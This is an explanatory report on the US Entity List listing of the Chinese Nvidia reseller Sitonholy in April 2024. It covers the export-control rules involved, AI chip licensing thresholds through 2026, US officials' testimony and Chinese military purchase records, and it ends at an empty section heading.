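# The April 2024 US Entity List rule and the Chinese chip reseller Sitonholy

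## What the rule did and what it changed for a chip reseller in China

On 11 April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 11 parties to its Entity List. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people to whom exports need a special licence. One of the 11 was SITONHOLY (Tianjin) Co., Ltd., a large Chinese reseller of Nvidia hardware. BIS listed it for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernization but did not specify the goods. A Commerce official had alleged in testimony to a Senate subcommittee the day before that they were AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models.

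### What Sitonholy sells

Sitonholy supplies business hardware based on Intel and Nvidia processors and runs a cloud business that includes gaming services, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. blacklists Intel's and Nvidia's key partner in China*. Most public information about its standing with Nvidia comes from the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, published in the days after the listing. Citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, the article described Sitonholy as one of a few "elite-level" providers of Nvidia data-centre products in China and said it had kept its franchise through strong sales year after year. Tom's Hardware called it one of many partners that American technology companies have in China. Both descriptions can be true, since a supplier can have many resellers and only a few in its top tier.

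The company also sold Huawei's Atlas servers and Ascend 910B chip, a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's A100. An order for AI servers from Sitonholy is therefore not necessarily an order for American chips.

### How BIS puts a company on the list

The Entity List is a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting dual-use goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024), the published text of the April rule, gives the standard for adding a party. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. They must have facts they could state, but they need not prove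 that a forbidden shipment took place, because a significant risk of future involvement is enough. The April rule contains no facts about any particular purchase by Sitonholy.

The End-User Review Committee decides which parties are on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a party by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want it removed.

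Companies get no formal warning because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, received the text on the morning of 10 April and published it the next day (volume 89, page 25503), and the rule took effect at once.

From that day, exporting an item subject to the EAR, reexporting it from a third country or transferring it inside China requires a licence if the listed company is a party to the transaction. Parties include purchasers and intermediaries as well as end users, so a server for a hospital needs a licence if the hospital orders it through Sitonholy. Most licence exceptions no longer apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications involving Sitonholy under a presumption of denial, which means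 it will refuse them unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant them. In the BIS press release on the rule, *Commerce Adds 11 Entities to the Entity List* (2024), Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, said that parties that misuse American technology "forfeit their ability to receive unlicensed shipments of U.S. goods."

### The eleven additions

Six of the new entries were in China, three in Russia and two in the United Arab Emirates. BIS sorted them into four groups by the reason for listing them.

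| Parties | Reason BIS gave | Review of licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Khalaj Trading and Mahdi Khalaj Amirhosseini (UAE) | Exporting, and trying to export, controlled goods from the United States to Iran through the UAE | Presumption of denial |
| Sitonholy (Tianjin), Beijing Anwise Technology, Linkzol (Beijing) Technology and Xi'an Like Innovative Information Technology (China) | Acquiring US-origin items for China's military modernization; in the case of Linkzol and Xi'an Like, also supporting military-intelligence end users | Presumption of denial |
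| Jiangxi Xintuo Enterprise (China) | Supporting Russia's military through the procurement and development of drones | Denial, with case-by-case review for food and medicine |
| Aerosila, Delta-Aero and ODK-Star (Russia); Shenzhen Jiasibo Technology (China) | Procuring aerospace parts for HESA, an Iranian aircraft manufacturer | Denial, with case-by-case review for food and medicine |

The only reason the rule gives for listing Sitonholy and Beijing Anwise is "acquiring and attempting to acquire U.S.-origin items" to help China modernize its military. BIS accused Linkzol and Xi'an Like of supporting military-intelligence end users, but it did not accuse Sitonholy of this. The wording does not specify what the items were, when Sitonholy sought them, how many attempts succeeded or who in the Chinese military stood to benefit. The rule does not mention AI chips or otherwise describe the goods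 that the four companies sought.

A savings clause allowed goods to proceed without the new licence until 13 May 2024 if they were aboard a carrier on their way to a port of export on 11 April, under an actual order. The clause did not cover hardware that Sitonholy had ordered but that was still in a supplier's warehouse that day.

### One name, one address and no footnote

Sitonholy's entry is among the least detailed in the rule. It lists one company name and one address, No. 1 Cuipu Road in a Tianjin industrial park, and no alias or affiliate. Linkzol's entry has an alias and five addresses in Beijing and Wuhan. The difference matters because exporters check customers against the list largely by name and address.

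The same rule added an alias to the entry for Shanghai Biren Intelligent Technology, a Chinese designer of AI chips that BIS had listed in October 2023. The entries for Biren and Sitonholy both require a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", with a presumption of denial. But Biren's entry also carries footnote 4, which widens the range of items that count as subject to the EAR.

An item is ordinarily subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, is of US origin, or is foreign-made but contains more than a permitted share of controlled American content. A chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan counts as foreign-produced, even though Nvidia designed it in California. The US government uses foreign direct product rules to cover such goods. These rules bring certain items under the EAR because they were made with American technology, software or equipment.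 In House testimony published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, said controls of this kind can apply even to "foreign-made items not normally subject to export controls".

Two of these rules matter here, and both are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, last updated in November 2024.

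The footnote 4 rule applies when the seller knows that a company marked with footnote 4 is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders. The item can be almost anything, provided that it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on American tools, so in practice a modern processor from Taiwan will meet that test.

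The advanced computing rule covers items bound for China whoever the buyer is, but only those in certain export classifications, chiefly 3A090 (advanced AI chips) and 4A090 (computers containing them). The Bureau of Industry and Security's August 2024 comparison table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)*, lists "any item" for the footnote 4 rule and specified classifications for the advanced computing rule.

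If Nvidia ships Biren a chip too weak for classification 3A090 directly from Taiwan to China, the sale needs a licence because footnote 4 brings the chip under the EAR. The same sale to Sitonholy ordinarily doesn't need one, because neither footnote 4 nor the 3A090 classification brings the chip under the EAR, and the Entity List requirement covers only items subject to the EAR. However, a chip that passes through the United States on its way is subject to the EAR in any case, and a separate rule covers any item for use in a supercomputer in China. BIS did not explain in the rule why it left the footnote off Sitonholy's entry. One possible reason is that the most powerful chips already needed a licence for China, so the footnote would have added only the weaker ones.

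### Which Nvidia chips the listing affected

By April 2024 two numbers decided whether an AI chip for data centres needed a licence for China. BIS had introduced the test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised its first AI chip controls of October 2022. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip came under the licence requirement if it met any of these conditions:

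- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the first threshold. The other figures below come from the same calculation, using published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Licence for any buyer in China on 10 April 2024? | Change for Sitonholy on 11 April |
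|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | A second licence requirement on top of the first |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | A second licence requirement on top of the first |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | Licence if the chip is subject to the EAR, for example when it ships from the United States |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | No | Same as the H20 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | No | Same as the H20 |

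Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 to fall slightly below the thresholds. It made them for Chinese customers after losing the right to sell the A100 and H100 in China, the South China Morning Post reported. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low to meet the second condition. The L20's TPP is above 1,600, but its density is slightly too low, and the L2's TPP is below 1,600.

The listing therefore made the least difference for the A100 and H100, the chips that mattered most. On 10 April, Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy either chip new from Nvidia, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. On 11 April, the listing added one more obstacle for Sitonholy. It made no difference that the chips were made in Taiwan, because the advanced computing rule already covered them.

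For the three weaker chips, whether a sale to Sitonholy needed a licence depended on where the chip was shipped from. An H20 from a warehouse in California now needed one, but under the text of the direct product rules, an H20 shipped directly from Taiwan did not. The listing most affected goods that had never been near the AI chip thresholds. An American-made Intel server processor, a network card or a cable that any ordinary Chinese firm could buy freely now required a licence for Sitonholy. So did American software and technical data that were not publicly available, which a reseller may need to support what it sells. Suppliers can also be more cautious than the law requires, and the newspaper's sources expected the listing to end Sitonholy's Nvidia distributorship.

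### US licensing of AI chips to China in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds no longer describe what China can buy. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 there. Then, in December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out the following month, as described in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

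The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The A100 and H100 meet both limits. Exporters still need a licence, and the conditions are strict. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users.

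The new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from any other country. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that sellers of foreign-made chips must therefore first import them into the United States and pay a 25 percent duty. This closes the Taiwan gap for a listed company, because an H200 in the United States is subject to the EAR and a sale to Sitonholy would need the Entity List licence with or without footnote 4. The January rule did not amend the Entity List, and applicants must certify that controls on particular end users do not prohibit the sale.

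BIS has approved AI chip sales to other Chinese companies. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records covering Nvidia and AMD. Sellers had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included sales to Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Department of War designates as Chinese military companies. That designation is separate from the Entity List and does not bring the same licence requirement. Sitonholy is on the Entity List, so even an application to send it a cable faces a presumption of denial.

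Approval also does not guarantee delivery. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had since stopped these sales and had no current plans to resume them. She gave no reason. Beijing has been restricting imports, and around 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting its permission.

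A further rule relevant to Sitonholy's cloud business took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The rule applies to Chinese companies in general, so it would cover a foreign data centre serving Sitonholy on that scale even if Sitonholy had never been on the Entity List.

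### Subsidiaries and sister companies

The April 2024 entry covers one legal entity, Sitonholy (Tianjin). Whether it also covers companies that Sitonholy owns depends on the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in September 2025 as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, and shortly before the year was up, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

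As of December 2026, the listing does not cover a subsidiary solely because a listed company owns it. A legally separate company that Sitonholy (Tianjin) owns outright can buy an American-made Intel processor on the same terms as any other Chinese firm, so long as Sitonholy (Tianjin) is not a party to the deal. If the suspension lapses in January, that subsidiary will need the same licence as its owner. A parent company, or a sister company under the same parent, would still not be covered, because the 50 percent test applies only to companies that the listed party owns.

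## What US officials said about the four companies

The allegation that Sitonholy, Linkzol, Xi'an Like and Beijing Anwise had sought AI chips comes from Kevin Kurland, then BIS's deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement and the senior career official in that part of the bureau. He made it under oath at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 10 April 2024, the day before BIS published the Entity List rule, which did not identify the goods the companies had sought. He described the four companies three times in about ninety minutes, and his accusation changed each time.

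### Three answers to three senators

Senator Rick Scott asked whether BIS was approving too many licences for China. Kurland replied that BIS was about to add six more Chinese companies to the Entity List, four of them "involved with providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, official transcript, 2025).

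Senator Mitt Romney then asked whether the United States could limit the supply of AI chips at all. At the end of an answer about supply chains, Kurland said BIS had that morning added four companies that were "explicitly diverting AI chips to the Chinese military weapons program".

Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, later asked him to say more about the new entries. This time he said BIS was listing four companies because they were "seeking to acquire AI chips" for China's military modernization program and military-intelligence end users.

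Kurland never named the four companies, but BIS listed only four of the six Chinese companies for supporting China's military, so it is clear which four he meant. A Reuters report by Freifeld and Chiacu, *Chinese firms helping military get AI chips added to US export blacklist*, matched his remarks to the names in the rule. Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Four More Chinese Firms for Helping Boost Military* (2024) credited the AI chip detail to Reuters. Senator Maggie Hassan's office quoted his answer to Scott in *Senator Hassan Leads Hearing on Strengthening National Security Through Export Control Enforcement*. All three accounts rely on Kurland, so none independently confirms the allegation.

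### Providing, diverting and trying to buy

The table compares his three descriptions with the reason BIS gave in the rule.

| Wording | Were the goods AI chips? | Did the companies obtain them? | Did the military receive them? | Did anyone break export rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Involved with providing" (to Scott) | Yes | Implied | Implied | Not stated |
| "Explicitly diverting" (to Romney) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied |
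| "Seeking to acquire" (to Hassan) | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Acquiring and attempting to acquire" (the rule) | Not stated | In some cases | Not stated | Not stated |

Providing chips to the military is not always an export violation. A reseller may have imported its stock lawfully, and whether a later sale breaks US rules depends on the chip, the date and the customer. "Involved with" is a broader description than providing chips, and could apply to a firm that only arranged a sale and never held the chips.

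Diversion, the most serious of the three accusations, means passing a controlled item to a user or use that the export rules forbid. To prove it, investigators would have to show that the chip was controlled, that the company passed it on, and that the rules barred the recipient from having it.

A company that asked for a quotation on chips has sought to acquire them, even if it never received the quotation.

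The rule's wording falls between these accusations. "Acquiring" means someone obtained something, but BIS used a single sentence for Sitonholy and Beijing Anwise together, so one may have bought goods while the other only tried to. BIS also referred to "U.S.-origin items", an odd description of Nvidia's AI chips, because the export rules treat chips made in Taiwan as foreign-produced. BIS may have used the phrase loosely, or the committee that approved the listing may also have had other goods in mind, such as servers or network equipment from the United States.

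The rule is the better guide to what the government was prepared to allege, because it records a decision by several departments. Kurland's answer to Hassan, who had asked directly about these companies, is the closest to it. He mentioned diversion only once. He also spoke loosely at other points that afternoon. He told Scott that the parties in the United Arab Emirates had supplied parts for Russian and Iranian drone programs, whereas BIS had listed them for sending controlled goods to Iran and had not mentioned drones. He put the number of Chinese companies already on the list at "over 800", but his written statement for the same hearing had "nearly 800". These slips are small, but they are a reason not to base a charge of diversion on one phrase in a spoken answer. They cast little doubt on his repeated statement that the case concerned AI chips and the Chinese military.

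In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accused only Linkzol and Xi'an Like of supporting military-intelligence end users, which are, broadly, intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces. In his answer to Hassan, Kurland mentioned such users while speaking of all four companies, and Freifeld and Chiacu's report gave the same combined description. Anyone relying on the testimony or the news coverage could wrongly conclude that BIS had accused Sitonholy of supplying Chinese military intelligence.

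### Hassan's request for details

Hassan asked what the companies had done to undermine export controls and "how egregious" the violations were. Kurland said they had sought to acquire AI chips, then discussed the resources his office needed and the officers it had stationed abroad. He did not specify a chip model, quantity, date, supplier or military customer. Hassan said she wanted to follow up and that the subcommittee might learn more the next day.

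The next day, 11 April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a press release that did not mention AI chips. The closest it came was a remark by Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, about stopping "our most critical tools from being used against us". Kurland later answered written questions from the subcommittee. His answers are in an appendix that begins on page 55 of the printed hearing record. The government's web text of the hearing omits the appendix.

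Enforcement officials have ordinary reasons to say little in public. BIS draws on intelligence, and disclosing details can expose a source or warn the subject of an investigation. James Mancuso of Homeland Security Investigations, who testified beside Kurland, told Hassan that the law limits what his agency can share even with companies it is trying to help. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how strong a case is.

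### Where nominations come from

Kurland (2024) said in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, that BIS's own export enforcement analysts make the "overwhelming majority" of Entity List nominations to the committee. The nominations are often tied to investigations by BIS agents. The analysts look at licence applications, inspections abroad and other sources. They give priority to certain technologies, including artificial intelligence and supercomputers, and to foreign militaries, intelligence services and the companies that supply them. A reseller of Nvidia servers that has military customers would fit both priorities.

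Kurland was a senior official in the office that makes most of the nominations, so he was well placed to know why these four companies were nominated. But his prepared testimony does not mention them.

BIS can also add a company to the Entity List without making any finding about what it bought. In an end-use check, BIS officers visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Under an October 2022 policy, a foreign government has 60 days to allow a check. If it doesn't, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the use of licence exceptions and adds record-keeping duties. After another 60 days without a completed check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and BIS completed over 130 there in the year and a half after it. BIS did not cite a failed check in Sitonholy's case.

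### What officials said a listing is for

Kurland told Romney that BIS had added the four companies "so that we can alert industry" and have suppliers "harden their supply chains". American manufacturers and distributors are supposed to check buyers against the list before they ship. The government publishes a free file, the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. A company can load it into its order system, which then flags orders from listed buyers. Kurland said BIS also works with customs officers to look for affected shipments from the day after a listing, and that they can detain goods or order them back.

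This approach depends on sellers knowing who the buyer is, so it works better against a company that orders in its own name than against one that buys through an intermediary BIS has not listed. Senator James Lankford compared the process to "whack-a-mole" and pointed out that Huawei had kept growing after BIS listed it in 2019. Kurland answered that the list is "not necessarily aimed at preventing their growth" but is meant to stop companies from misusing American technology. By that measure, changes in Sitonholy's sales would not by themselves show whether the listing had worked.

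### Listing and punishment

The Entity List restricts what a company can receive. It does not impose a fine or a prison term.

Romney asked Kurland what penalties faced the corporations that had been shipping the chips to China. Kurland said violators faced up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million in criminal cases. In administrative cases, which BIS brings itself, he said the maximum was $365,000 or twice the value of each violation. These penalties apply to people and companies that break the export rules, often the sellers. In 2023, Seagate, an American hard drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million for shipping drives to Huawei without a licence. Jonathan Soong, who worked for a NASA contractor, received 20 months in prison for exporting software to Beihang University, a Chinese institution on the Entity List.

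Foreign buyers and brokers can face charges too. In December 2023, US prosecutors charged a Belgian, Hans De Geetere, over alleged exports of military-grade technology to China and Russia. Belgian authorities arrested him, and BIS added him and his companies to the Entity List at the same time. Kurland included the case among 17 enforcement actions since the start of 2023. None of the 17 involved Sitonholy or the three companies listed with it, and neither the rule nor the BIS press release mentions a criminal or administrative charge against any of the four companies.

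The absence of a charge is weak evidence of innocence. Eun Young Choi, the Justice Department's witness at the hearing, said it can be difficult to hold people criminally accountable in China and Hong Kong. BIS can restrict a company's supplies without bringing anyone before an American court, so listing is easier than prosecution even where prosecutors might have a case.

### How China and the companies responded

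On 11 April a Reuters journalist asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about four companies that had sought AI chips for China's military. She objected to American "abuse" of the Entity List, urged Washington to stop politicizing trade and technology, and promised to protect Chinese companies (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on April 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not say whether the four had bought chips or whom they had supplied.

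The commerce ministry went a little further that day. Zhong (2024) reported in *China urges US to correct wrongful actions against Chinese companies* that the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, described American concerns about Russia and military affairs as a pretext and the listings as economic coercion. The spokesman thus disputed the motive for the listings, but he gave no facts about what any of the six Chinese companies had bought or sold.

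Freifeld and Chiacu wrote in their Reuters report that the four companies could not be reached for comment. Reuters had only about a day to find them, so the lack of comment is neither an admission nor a refusal to answer.

### How a company can challenge its listing

A listed company can ask for removal by writing to the chair of the End-User Review Committee and giving its reasons. Every department on the committee has to agree. If the committee refuses, the regulations provide no further appeal within the Commerce Department.

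Bloomberg noted that removals are rare. The exception it gave was a Chinese government laboratory, which the United States took off the list as part of a deal on fentanyl. The laboratory belonged to China's Ministry of Public Security, and members of Congress pressed BIS officials about the deal at a hearing in December 2023, according to WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*, a trade newsletter report. Sitonholy could benefit from a similar deal only if Beijing asked for one.

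Court rulings add little. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang challenged its listing, which BIS had based on allegations of forced labour. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow BIS to list anyone over human rights. A lower court refused to suspend the listing while the case went on, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that refusal.

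Congress had exempted decisions under the act from the ordinary court review of government agencies, in which a judge can ask whether a decision was reasonable and supported by evidence. The company instead had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and the judges thought it unlikely to succeed.

Sitonholy would have a harder case on this point than the textile company did, because BIS said it listed Sitonholy for supporting China's military. Under the act, one purpose of export controls is to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US security.

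## What Chinese purchase records show

China's military buys some of its computing equipment through public tenders. A unit posts a request, companies bid, and the unit announces the winner, sometimes with the product and price. Researchers and journalists have found two awards to Sitonholy in these notices, one from 2020 and one from 2022. Summaries and press accounts of their work do not mention Linkzol, Xi'an Like or Beijing Anwise, so the public case against those three companies rests on what US officials have said.

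### The 2020 contract for Titan V cards

CSET's *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 study of how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, obtains AI chips, revealed the older award. CSET collected about 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, of which about 21,000 were for equipment. Zafar explained in *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel’s Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* that a search for terms such as "processor" and "GPU" narrowed these to 323 contracts, 24 of which explicitly mentioned chips useful for AI. CSET counted 97 chips in the 24 contracts, nearly all designed by four American companies: Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. Many of the contracts gave no quantity, so the real total was probably higher.

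Sitonholy was one of seven Chinese companies that had won the contracts. In April 2020 it won a contract to supply Nvidia's Titan V graphics cards to the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, the military's leading research institute, according to The Epoch Times' *How the Chinese Military Is Buying American AI Chips* (2022). The Titan V was a desktop workstation card that researchers could also use to train AI models.

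This was two and a half years before the first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022. CSET concluded that probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from the United States or any other government. Most were GPUs, which the United States did not control at the time. A separate rule restricted exports to Chinese military users, but it did not cover chips made abroad and shipped from outside the United States. None of the seven suppliers was on the Entity List.

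The Titan V would not have met the 2023 thresholds either. Nvidia rated it at 110 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 110 × 16 = 1,760. A chip with that TPP needed a licence only if its performance density was at least 3.2, and the Titan V's is about 2.2.

The contract is therefore good evidence that Sitonholy was willing to sell AI hardware to the military, but it does little to show diversion, because the cards were probably not under export controls. If Kurland meant this sale when he spoke of "diverting" chips, he used the wrong word, though "providing" would be accurate if Sitonholy delivered the cards.

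Sitonholy also did business more openly than some of the other suppliers. It advertised its partnership with Nvidia on its website, and its customers included 80 percent of the Chinese universities working on AI, The Epoch Times reported. The military may have been one of many customers. By contrast, Beijing Hengsheng Technology, which won a contract in August 2020 to supply Nvidia and Xilinx processors to a subsidiary of a state-owned aerospace group, looked to CSET like a front company. It shared contact email addresses with dozens of other Beijing consulting firms.

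The press accounts name only two of the seven suppliers, Sitonholy and Beijing Hengsheng. Another was in Xi'an, where Xi'an Like is based, but a shared city is far too little evidence to conclude that they are the same company.

### The 2022 award in Guangdong

The later award, from 2022, is harder to interpret. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that Sitonholy won a bid that year to supply "high-speed data processing accelerators" to a military cyber unit in Guangdong province. The unit now belongs to the Cyberspace Force, the cyberwarfare branch that China created in April 2024 from part of an older service. The contract was worth 780,000 yuan, or about $117,000, enough to buy about a dozen A100s when each cost roughly $10,000.

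The Wire China presented the bid as an attempt to sell Nvidia products, and Sitonholy was an elite Nvidia partner at the time. But the article did not give the product model or the month, and the legal position depends on both. An A100 imported in December 2022 needed a licence under the AI chip controls, but one imported that March did not, because the controls did not yet exist. A less powerful accelerator might have needed no licence in either month.

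There is also no record of whether Sitonholy fulfilled the contract. But this award is the closest public match to the reason BIS gave for the listing, because a company that wins such a contract has at least committed to finding the goods. BIS has not disclosed whether it knew of this award or relied on it.

### The studies of 2026

Four more studies appeared in 2026, while Congress and the White House were arguing over which chips Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. In April McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described military requests for AI hardware they had collected at CSET. In June WireScreen (2026), a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, announced a study of six years of procurement in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips*. In July The Wire China used WireScreen's database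 to look up the Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined purchases by universities and research institutes.

| Study | Period | What the researchers found | Does it name any of the four companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McFaul and Bresnick, April | 2023 to 2026 | Hundreds of military requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware | No |
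| WireScreen, June | 2019 to 2025 | More than 3,800 records, over 540 of them naming a chip model; 374 companies in the supply network | Not in its public summary; The Wire China's article on the study describes Sitonholy's 2022 award |
| The Wire China, July | Since 2022 | At least 23 Nvidia partners, out of more than 120 in China, that won bids from buyers on the Entity List because of military ties | Not in the article's text |
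| C4ADS, July and September | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million | Not in its fact sheet or summary |

None of this published material describes a bid by Sitonholy after April 2024, or a bid by any of the other three companies at any time. That is weak evidence that they stopped selling to the military, or never did, because the published material could easily leave out their bids. McFaul and Bresnick looked mainly at requests, which a buyer publishes before choosing a supplier. WireScreen provides its full report only to those who ask for it, and its public summary does not list the 374 companies.

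The Wire China started from Nvidia's partner directory from July 2026. Sitonholy may no longer have been listed there, because Nvidia had told the magazine a month earlier that the two companies had not done business for several years. C4ADS covered only six and a half months, and the buyers it examined were not military units, although most had ties to the government and the defence industry.

The studies support the general claim that Chinese military buyers wanted Nvidia's best chips and kept asking for them after the United States restricted their sale. WireScreen found the A100 in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 controls. Buyers came from almost every branch of the military.

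Not all of these records suggest a breach of US rules. The A100 count includes requests from before October 2022. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the roughly twelve months when companies could lawfully sell that chip to China, so an A800 sale in that period would have broken the rules only for another reason, such as the buyer being on the Entity List. The Wire China's count of "export-controlled" chips, nearly half of all the requests, combines the A100 and A800 and so includes many requests for chips that were legal to import at the time.

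The partner study has a similar complication, because weaker Nvidia chips made outside the United States can be lawful to sell even to a university on the Entity List. CSET analysts estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China. A bid by an Nvidia partner also may not include Nvidia products. Shandong Yiran, a partner that had won contracts with a naval aviation university and an unnamed military unit, told The Wire China that none of those deals included Nvidia products. Any Sitonholy contract that does not specify a chip might likewise be for Huawei hardware.

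C4ADS's results are narrower but firmer, because it counted only restricted chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. The 56 chips it counted cost an average of about $30,000 each. In one contract, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s through a company that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The evidence is still uneven, because one of the example purchases in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* was a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards that had no winner yet.

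### What a purchase record leaves out

A tender shows that a buyer wanted a product, and an award shows that a company promised to supply it, sometimes at a stated price. Proving delivery would require other evidence, such as an acceptance certificate, a customs record or a serial number.

The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reported that the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver the chips but do not confirm delivery. WireScreen's claims go further. Its press release describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, and John Costello, who wrote the study, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military.

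Costello is probably right about the overall pattern. Military units awarded contracts for these chips over several years, and it would be surprising if every supplier had failed to deliver. CSET's researchers could not confirm deliveries either, but they thought the suppliers in their 2020 contracts were fully capable of delivering. Still, a pattern across hundreds of contracts doesn't show whether a particular one was filled, and some purchases did fail. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research institute on the Entity List, could not complete bids it had posted for American AI hardware and had to repost them in another form. Sitonholy's Guangdong contract could also have failed, particularly if the October 2022 controls took effect before the chips were delivered.

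The published records are also incomplete. During the months of 2020 that CSET studied, the PLA awarded nearly 2,000 classified contracts, any of which could have involved AI chips. Other notices omit the buyer's name, which usually means the buyer is a sensitive state organization. The military can also stop publishing a type of purchase, and it has more reason to do so now that American analysts read its tenders and name the suppliers.

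Published contracts can hide purchases of Nvidia chips. In late 2022 a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing hired a telecommunications design institute for building work worth 2.56 million yuan, and the required deliverables included four Nvidia workstations. WireScreen found that military buyers often sought Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the transaction looked like a domestic purchase. Some stopped buying hardware and rented it instead, which leaves no shipment for customs officers to stop. The military's logistics force, for example, awarded a 20 million yuan contract for time on GPUs in a commercial data centre.

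Purchase records can also miss a reseller's sales, because a notice identifies the winning bidder but usually not the bidder's supplier. If Sitonholy supplied a smaller firm that then won a military contract, only the smaller firm would appear. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt to the controls, partly by buying through new kinds of companies, from established technology firms to shell companies. A company on the Entity List that disappeared from the records might therefore have lost its military business, or it might have started supplying the winning bidders instead.

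### Nvidia's reply

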